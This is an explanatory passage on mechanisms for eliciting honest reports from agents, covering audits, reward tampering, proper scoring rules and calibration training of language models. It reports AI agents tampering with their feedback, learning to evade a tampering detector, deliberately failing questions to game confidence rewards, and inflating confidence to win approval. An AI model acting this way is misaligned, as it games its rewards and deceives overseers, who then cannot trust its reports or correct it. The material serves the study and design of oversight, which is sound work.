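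| Number of checks | Lies that escape if the checks are independent | Lies that escape with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

A principal who tested each check separately would see the same 50 per cent catch rate in both cases. The 20 per cent figure is also too optimistic if agents choose their lies. An agent who knows about the blind spot will tell only lies that fall into it. None of these lies are caught, so q is zero and no fine helps. Training can lead to the same result without the agent planning it, because agents optimised against a checker can learn to satisfy it.

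Su recognises that the assumption fails if an agent can influence which check it faces, and asks teams to report where their checks overlap. The suggested checks are the agent's own account, the log of the tools it used, and a test that runs its output. Because these differ in kind, they probably share fewer blind spots than three AI reviewers of the same design would. But Su's simulation offers little evidence for the bound, because replacing a review based on several measures with one based on success alone raised the gaming rate only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent.

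### When the auditor works for the audited

The formulas also assume that whoever runs the checks wants to find the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to submit yearly emissions measurements by an outside auditor, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The official penalties for false audits were severe, including loss of the auditor's licence, so F was large. But p was close to zero, because the regulator thought the reports unreliable and hardly used them.

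*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged so little had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

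The researchers worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the measurements. In the first year, each auditor got a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. In the second, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

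Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution limit. Many were just below the limit, much as workers' reports bunch at a bonus target. The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The figures come from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports on the same experiment.

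| System | Auditors' readings | Independent repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central pay | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from bringing in more honest people.

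Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 per cent fall. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

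The experiment can't show which part of the reform caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Assigning auditors at random removed their hope of repeat business from a satisfied factory, which lowered g. The repeat measurements raised p. The fee was well above the roughly 24,000 rupees that factories had been paying, so auditors had more to lose from exclusion, which raised L. All three changes make honesty more profitable in the deterrence formula. Duflo and colleagues also have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it comes from comparing the two years instead of from randomly assigning the bonus.

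Some auditors kept lying under the new system, though less than before. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, found that false reports of compliance were most common for the pollutants most likely to trigger a sanction, and this pattern persisted after the reform. The reform also did not deal with plants that filed no audit, and about 30 per cent of plants in the new system filed none in either year, often without punishment.

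More frequent inspections had less effect. In a second part of the experiment, extra teams raised government visits to randomly chosen plants from about two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Inspections raise p only if they lead to penalties, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that a sanction was still several steps away from an inspection.

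### When the agent can reach the scorer

A factory that hires its own auditor influences the measurement by choosing who makes it, but an AI system may be able to change the measurement directly. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent alters the process that produces its feedback instead of doing the task. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which could learn to make the user easier to please.

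Their remedy, decoupled approval, separates the choice of which action the agent takes from the choice of which action the supervisor evaluates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and queries the supervisor about how good the other would have been. Training uses only that answer.

Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor rates work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating recorded at that step. The table shows the rating the agent receives.

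| Action carried out | Asked about working | Asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

In standard training, the agent asks about the action it has just taken, so it scores 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. Decoupled approval uses all four cells, and working scores one point more than tampering in both rows. The agent can still tamper, but it gains nothing by doing so because the extra 10 goes to whichever action it asks about.

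Uesato and colleagues prove this for a common training method, in which each update makes an action more likely in proportion to its rating. Let k be the action asked about, δ(k) its true rating and c the amount added by tampering. If ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)]

The term with c drops out because ∇log π(k) averages to zero and c depends only on the other action, which the agent drew independently. So on average, tampering does not affect training.

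The proof requires tampering to add the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Suppose it instead adds 10 only to ratings of tampering itself, as might happen if the agent persuaded the supervisor that tampering is good. If the agent tampers in a share x of steps, tampering then earns an average rating of 10x, against 1 for working. If the agent tampers in more than a tenth of steps, training therefore makes it tamper more. The method removes the incentive for some kinds of tampering but can reinforce others.

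The researchers tested it in a simulated 3D world where agents earned points by collecting apples. The positions of movable blocks recorded the feedback, so an agent could change its score by moving them. Two learning algorithms used approval, and the table gives both results where they differ.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
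| Standard reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, which is probably the rate of accidents. The better version of decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement came from training on approval, before decoupling. An agent trained on approval tries only to win approval for its next action, because the supervisor's rating already takes later consequences into account. It has no reason to look for a block to move. Decoupling, which asks the supervisor about a different action, then removed most or all of the remaining excess.

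An agent can learn to evade a check that is used during its training. The detector flagged 98 per cent of episodes when the researchers tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent trained against the detector tampered without being detected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The supervisor in these tests was unusually good. It was a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so its ratings reflected each action's long-term value. A human supervisor would have to judge the consequences of an action that the agent may never carry out, often in a field where the agent knows more. If the supervisor misjudges those consequences, the agent learns to do what looks good to the supervisor, even though nobody has tampered with the score.

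## Scoring rules that make the true probability the best report

A principal cannot always catch a false report, even after learning the facts. If an agent says its answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the answer is wrong, that doesn't show the agent lied, because an honest agent who says 90 per cent expects to be wrong one time in ten. But the principal can choose a payment rule under which the agent expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule.

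Let p be the probability the agent believes and q the probability it reports. An obvious rule is to pay q dollars if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong, so that confidence earns more when the agent is right and less when it is wrong. An agent with a belief of 0.7 then expects

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This rises with q, so the agent reports 1, as does every agent with a belief above one-half. Agents with beliefs below one-half report 0.

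A small change fixes this. Let o be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pay

1 − (q − o)²

The table shows what an agent with a belief of 0.7 expects to earn under each rule.

| Reported probability | Pay q or 1 − q | Pay 1 − (q − o)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 0.6 | $0.54 | $0.78 |
| 0.7 | $0.58 | $0.79 |
| 0.8 | $0.62 | $0.78 |
| 0.9 | $0.66 | $0.75 |
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

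For any belief, the expected payment under the second rule works out to

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when the agent tells the truth. The squared error (q − o)² is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. A lower Brier score is better, so the principal subtracts it.

The penalty for a small lie is tiny. An agent that overstates its belief by 0.1 loses one cent out of a possible dollar, and one that overstates it by 0.3 loses nine cents.

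### The logarithmic rule and the general form

Another proper rule pays ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. These payments are never positive, but the principal can add a fixed fee. The expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero at q = p. An agent who believes the probability is 0.7 expects −0.61 from reporting 0.7 and −1.39 from reporting 0.99.

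The two rules differ most in how they penalize reports of certainty. Under the squared rule, an agent that believes 0.99 but reports 1 loses only 0.0001 on average by doing so. Under the logarithmic rule, its expected loss is infinite because the event might not happen. No agent can pay an infinite penalty, so a principal who uses this rule has to limit reports to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 how to build every proper rule from a convex curve, which bends upwards like a bowl. The curve, G(p), is the payment an honest agent with belief p expects. Under the squared rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and 0.75 when p is 0.5.

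Suppose an agent reports the same q whatever probability p it believes. Its expected payment is p times the payment for a right answer plus 1 − p times the payment for a wrong one, which is a straight line in p. The line meets the curve for honest reporting at p = q, where the agent's report matches its belief. If honesty is always best, the line can't rise above the curve anywhere else, so it must be the curve's tangent at q. This holds for every q, so the curve lies on or above all its tangents and is therefore convex.

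The same argument works in reverse. A principal can draw any smooth convex curve and pay for a report of q according to the tangent at q, using the tangent's height at p = 1 if the answer is right and at p = 0 if it is wrong. The agent then expects G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), where G′ is the slope of the curve, so misreporting costs it

G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)G′(q)

The expected score lost by reporting q instead of the true belief is the vertical gap, at that belief, between the curve and its tangent at q. The gap is zero for a true report and never negative. If the curve has no straight stretches, the gap is positive for every false report. For example, if someone believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 1 under the squared rule, the curve's height at 0.7 is 0.79 and the tangent's is 0.70. The gap of 0.09 is the squared distance between 1 and 0.7.

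Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score lost by misreporting is the KL divergence between the belief and the report. This is not a true distance, because swapping the belief and the report can change its value. Reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.15, while reporting 0.7 with a belief of 0.9 lowers it by 0.12.

### What the proof assumes

The principal eventually has to learn the outcome to score the report, although some rules for unobservable facts compare agents' reports with one another instead. The principal's information also has to be accurate. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. An agent that gives its answer a 0.7 chance of being right then does best to report 0.73, its chance of passing.

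The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about its expected score, but many people would accept a lower average payment to avoid a bad result. If the agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its payment and it believes the probability is 0.7, its best report under the squared rule is about 0.65. The principal can correct this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.91 gives a 91 per cent chance of winning $100. An agent that wants the prize will then try to maximize its expected score, however much it dislikes risk.

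A contest in which only the top scorer wins breaks the assumption differently, because a bold forecast that happens to come true beats a cautious one. The assumption also fails when the forecaster has any other stake in the report, such as when an agent gets more freedom to act if it sounds sure.

Proper scoring rules reward an agent for reporting its belief honestly, even when the belief is inaccurate, but they also give the agent a reason to improve it. Under the squared rule, an agent with a belief of 0.5 expects a score of 0.75. If some research would move that belief to either 0.1 or 0.9, the expected score rises to 0.91.

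### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use a cruder payout rule. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gave even slight credit for expressing uncertainty.

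Developers choose between models and training methods partly on these scores, so the grading can encourage guessing even if no model trains on the test. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column of the table gives each model's score with a point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions with the deduction |
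|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Their remedy is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. If the principal wants an answer only when the agent's belief exceeds a threshold t, the penalty should be

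t/(1 − t)

Answering then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. An agent with a belief of 0.8 expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one with a belief of 0.7 expects to lose 0.2. Awarding t points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer leads to the same choices.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers have all since released newer models. Each model answered SimpleQA with and without a safeguard that generated two answers and withheld both if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a one-point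 penalty, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same reversal, so a developer who went by the ordinary score would have rejected a method that reduced errors.

Stating the penalty did not make the models good at estimating whether their answers were correct. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

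Training a model on stated penalties has also worked poorly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model a random threshold with each mathematics problem and applied the matching penalty. The model learned to refuse more often, but at about the same rate for every threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

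They had more success when the model stated its confidence and a program decided, for each threshold, whether that was high enough to count as an answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a withheld one t, and average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that reports q then earns q + (1 − q²)/2 if it is right and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these amounts and subtracting 1 gives

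2q − q² if right, and −q² if wrong

This rule is proper because it equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. A single penalty shows only whether the agent's belief is above one threshold, while averaging over all thresholds gives the agent a reason to report its exact belief. Wu and colleagues' model had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they trained it only on mathematics and it answered far fewer questions correctly.

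### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models on this reward, under the name RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With o again equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

o − (q − o)²

They prove that it makes the true probability of being right the best report for any answer the model gives. They also prove that, among answers with honest reports, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average. If p is the probability that an answer is right, an honest report earns an average of p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09.

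They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would face real uncertainty. They then tested it on questions with all the necessary paragraphs. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across the groups.

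| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers nearly always reported a confidence above 90 per cent. Its training had not rewarded accurate confidence, so it is a weak baseline. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model only to judge the first one's answers, and this had a calibration error of 0.07. RLCR did slightly better with only one model.

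A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is not useful. If it was right 62 per cent of the time and always said "62 per cent", it would have no calibration error, but its reports would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A better test of usefulness is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For RLCR this happened about 69 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. Its average Brier score was 0.21, which is better than the 0.24 it would get by always saying "62 per cent". The RLCR model's confidence is therefore well calibrated on average but only moderately informative.

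On unfamiliar datasets, the error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) later extended the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence.

RLCR asks the model to write an analysis of its doubts before it states a confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

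### Failing on purpose

An honest agent's expected payment under the squared rule is highest at both ends of the curve, where the agent is certain. A weather forecaster can become certain only by learning more about the weather. An agent that supplies its own answer can do so more easily, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. It then earns the full dollar because its report is perfectly accurate.

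Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took the model with 63 per cent accuracy and continued its training on the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. This is proxy gaming, even though every report the model made was true.

A reward for right answers prevents this only if it is large enough relative to the confidence score. Suppose the score counts k times as much as in RLCR, so that the reward is o − k(q − o)². An honest attempt then earns on average

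p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 2, this simplifies to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one-half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns zero.

| Belief in the best answer | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

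With k = 2, the model therefore does best by attempting the questions it will probably get right and failing the rest on purpose. In general, it does better to fail on purpose when it thinks its chance of answering correctly is below 1 − 1/k, so with k = 4 it should attempt only questions where it thinks that chance is above 0.75.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". They tested several such rewards, mostly on a model with three billion parameters. When they trained it on the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, its accuracy was below 0.1 per cent on all four datasets. The next table gives its accuracy when they also rewarded right answers. "Reduced HotpotQA" is their version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random.

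| Questions | Right answers only | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Reduced HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Reduced HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | under 0.1% |

The results on the reduced HotpotQA questions fit the theory well. With k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The mathematics results fit less well. The model answered fewer than a third of the hard BigMath questions correctly, so it could have gained by failing many of them, but its accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath it gave up on every question, even easy ones it could otherwise answer correctly more than half the time.

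Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that the formula rewards most. Damani and colleagues used a reward that combined correctness with the logarithmic score. On a simple guessing game, the model learned to submit an invalid answer every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward produced an accuracy of 59.5 per cent and no sign of deliberate failure.

Partial gaming may be harder to notice than a collapse, because a model's overall accuracy can rise throughout training if it improves on easy questions while it stops attempting hard ones. The model also loses the chance to get better at the hard questions. Some principals might still welcome the abstentions, since answering "Unknown" with zero confidence at least misleads no one. But a principal who wants abstention can choose the threshold openly, as Kalai and colleagues propose, instead of getting one by accident from the weight on the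 confidence score.

### When failing never pays

Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They require that the true probability is always a best report, that the model never loses by giving honest reports on answers more likely to be right, and that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. A reward with smooth f and g meets these requirements if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

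1. At every q, the slopes of f and g balance, so that qf′(q) + (1 − q)g′(q) = 0.
2. As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so that f(0) ≥ g(0).

The first two conditions make honesty a best report. The third removes the gain from deliberate failure, and a short calculation shows why. An honest model with belief p expects G(p) = pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). The slope of G is

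f(p) − g(p) + [pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p)]

The first condition makes the bracket zero, which leaves f(p) − g(p). So a better answer increases the expected reward wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. By the second condition, f − g never shrinks as confidence rises, so the principal only has to check it at zero confidence.

Under the weighted Brier reward, a right answer with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k must be at most 1 to keep the wrong answer from earning more. The squared rule on its own fails because, at zero confidence, it gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The logarithmic score fails however large a bonus the principal adds for right answers, because the score for a right answer, ln q, falls without limit as q approaches zero. Setting a minimum confidence solves this. When Tan and colleagues allowed no report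 below about 0.5 per cent and gave the logarithmic score a weight of about 0.19, accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for right answers.

Plain right-or-wrong grading also passes all three conditions, because the stated confidence doesn't affect what it pays. Like the flat fee, it makes every report equally good, so an honest report only ties for best. For honesty to be the only best report, f must rise and g must fall at every step.

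Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to stop the confidence score from affecting the answer. Damani and colleagues tried this by training the model only on the text after the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent and the calibration error was 0.08, but the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance.

Rewards that meet the conditions still differ in which mistakes they penalize most. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For a model whose belief is 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, whereas under the squared rule either report lowers it by 0.04. In most of their tests, models trained on rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily were less overconfident. Such rewards are useful to a principal who loses more by trusting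 a wrong answer than by doubting a right one.

The same reward also shows a limit of the conditions. On hard DeepMath questions, it left the model with an accuracy of 29.2 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for the model rewarded only for right answers. Failing on purpose never raises the expected reward, but trying may raise it only slightly. An honest attempt with a belief of 0.1 earns about 0.005 on average, compared with 0.01 under RLCR and 0.1 under plain right-or-wrong grading. That may be too little for training to pick up, although Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation. A principal can strengthen the incentive to try by lowering k. With k = 0.5, the same attempt earns 0.055, but the penalty for a false report is halved.

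## When the report also decides what the agent may do

Principals usually ask for forecasts so they can act on them. If the agent cares what the principal does, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty, because the report affects both the agent's score for accuracy and what it gains from the decision.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a ceremony in the park and a rented banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose the kickback is $9, and the mayor pays the forecaster $100 × [1 − (r − o)²], where r is the reported chance of rain and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. The mayor rents the hall if r is at least 0.5. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 loses $4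 of the mayor's payment on average by reporting 0.5, but gains the $9 kickback. The lie is profitable for any forecaster whose belief is between 0.2 and 0.5.

Boutilier's remedy is to pay a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor deducts $9 whenever she rents the hall, which cancels the kickback and leaves only the score. Boutilier's published version (2012) uses the example of a division head who forecasts demand for a product the division would like to develop. It proves that every payment rule that restores honesty has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know the decision maker's threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can see afterwards which decision was made.

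But the principal has to know how much the decision is worth to the expert. If the kickback is really $10, a $9 deduction leaves $1 of it, and experts within 0.1 of the threshold still lie. A score that penalises misreporting more heavily near the threshold narrows this range.

### Approval in proportion to the report

An AI system is in the forecaster's position when it states how likely an action is to succeed and needs a high enough number to get permission to act. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a principal who cannot charge the agent for approval and controls only the approval rule. Let a(r) be the probability that the principal approves after a report of r. Under the squared rule, the agent chooses r to maximise

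γa(r) − β(r − p)²

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight on accuracy.

In the simplest case the principal approves with probability r, so that each unit reported is worth γ. The agent's best report is then

r = p + γ/(2β)

which is the lying-cost formula with k = 2β. With β = $100 and γ = $9, every agent adds 0.045, and anyone who reads the reports can subtract it again. The exceptions are agents with beliefs above 0.955, who all report 1. Under the logarithmic score the inflation varies with the report, but a reader can still recover the belief, which is r − (γ/β)r(1 − r).

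Even if the principal can work out the agent's belief from its report, proportional approval still leads to bad decisions. Suppose a successful action earns the principal $100, a failed one loses $100, and refusing permission earns nothing. The break-even belief is 0.5, so the principal wants to refuse an agent with a belief of 0.45 and approve one with a belief of 0.55. Proportional approval instead gives the first agent permission 49.5 per cent of the time and the second 59.5 per cent of the time. The principal could subtract 0.045 from each report and approve whenever the result is at least 0.5, but agents would then choose their reports to suit the new rule.

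Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the principal's best approval rule cannot be affine (a straight line in the report) when perfect screening is possible, meaning that the principal can approve every agent above the break-even belief and none below it. A straight line raises the chance of approval gradually, so if the break-even belief is 0.5, it cannot reject every agent at 0.49 and approve every agent at 0.51. The best rule therefore has to bend or jump somewhere. This makes exaggeration profitable for agents just short of the jump, because a small lie lowers their expected score only slightly under a proper scoring rule, while approval is worth a fixed amount.

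### The reserve report

If the principal approves every report of at least 0.5, agents with beliefs as low as 0.2 get through, just as the mayor's forecaster did. The solution is to raise the bar until an agent exactly at the break-even belief would pay as much to reach it as approval is worth. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve report, r₀. Under the squared rule,

(r₀ − 0.5)² = γ/β = 0.09

so the bar belongs at 0.8. The table shows how agents respond.

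| Belief | Expected loss from reporting 0.8 | Value of approval | Best report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | $12.25 | $9 | 0.45 | Refused |
| 0.5 | $9 | $9 | 0.5 or 0.8 | Either |
| 0.6 | $4 | $9 | 0.8 | Approved |
| 0.75 | $0.25 | $9 | 0.8 | Approved |
| 0.9 | not needed | $9 | 0.9 | Approved |

Every decision is correct except at exactly 0.5, where the principal is indifferent. If agents' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the principal gains the following amounts per agent, before paying for the scores.

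| Approval rule | Agents who get approval | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | all, with varying probability | about $17 |
| Bar at 0.5 | beliefs above 0.2 | $16 |
| Bar at 0.8 | beliefs above 0.5 | $25 |
| Bar at 0.9 | beliefs above 0.6 | $24 |

The reserve report depends only on the break-even belief, the ratio γ/β and the scoring rule, not on how many good or bad agents there are. With the logarithmic score and the same ratio, the reserve report would be about 0.70.

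Approval can also rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.65 to certainty at 0.8, instead of jumping at the bar, without changing the decisions. If it rose more gently, agents just above the break-even belief would report below the bar and accept a lower chance of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the loss from a slope slightly below this critical one grows with the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

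### The price of correct decisions

The principal gives up truthful numbers, because every agent with a belief between 0.5 and 0.8 reports 0.8, and the principal can't correct the reports afterwards to recover what each agent believed. This doesn't matter if the principal uses the report only to grant or refuse permission, but it does if a doctor reads the number as a patient's risk, an insurer sets a premium from it, or somebody averages it with other inflated forecasts.

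Boutilier's deduction would restore honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, where the bar works, charging the agent γ for approval leads to the same decisions as the bar, so the principal would gain only honesty from the charge. They doubt that the principal could charge an AI agent that has no money and whose training reward someone else has already fixed. Whoever controls that reward can reduce the inflation by giving accuracy more weight. If γ/β falls from 0.09 to 0.01, the bar drops to 0.6 and nobody exaggerates by more than 0.1.

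Both remedies require an estimate of how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth $16 to the agent instead of $9, a bar at 0.8 lets in every agent with a belief above 0.4. In the example this costs the principal only $1 per agent, but it would cost more if many agents had beliefs just below 0.5. Lovén and Tarkoma support their results with proofs and numerical examples, not with tests on trained models. Their agent makes a single request and finds the most profitable report exactly. The earlier experiments with confidence rewards showed that training may not produce such an agent.

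No bar works if approval is worth too much. In the example the limit is $25, which is what an agent with a belief of 0.5 loses on average by reporting 1. If approval is worth $50, agents with beliefs as low as 0.29 will report 1 to get it. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving only some of the agents who report 1. Approving half of them lowers the expected value of reporting 1 to $25, so only agents with beliefs above 0.5 do it.

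They prove that this is the best rule among those that refuse everyone below the break-even belief, but do not establish how it compares with rules that approve some bad agents. In this example it earns less: approving half of the good agents earns the principal $12.50 on average, while approving every report of 1 earns about $21, even though bad agents also get in. However, partial approval always earns more than approving nobody, whereas a rule that admits bad agents can lose money if there are enough of them.

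The logarithmic score has no such limit because its penalties can be infinite. If the principal caps reports at 0.99, the limit returns at about 1.6 times β in this example.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome, just as the mayor's decision doesn't affect the weather. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes this and cites an explicit statement of the assumption from 1956. A forecast that does affect what it predicts is called performative, and an agent making one can be tempted to lie even if it only wants a good score.

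Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which readers check before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Suppose a report of r makes the chance of a run

0.3 + 0.5r

The only accurate report is 0.6, which makes the chance of a run 0.6. Under the squared rule, with a top score of 1, it scores 0.76 on average. A report of 1 raises the chance to 0.8 and scores 0.80 on average. The agent therefore does best with a forecast that overstates the chance by 0.2 and makes a run more likely. Proper scoring rules give higher average scores when the outcome is easier to predict, so an agent that can influence the outcome gains by making it more predictable.

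Oesterheld and colleagues call a report honest if it matches what the agent believes after making it. They show that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest report is not the agent's best one. For yes-or-no events, a principal who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the event can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close to honest as they like. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

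In 948 simulated cases that Oesterheld and colleagues generated at random, with five outcomes and the squared rule, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. Because the cases were random, this figure doesn't show how large the error would be for real forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no events, in a model that also includes audits.

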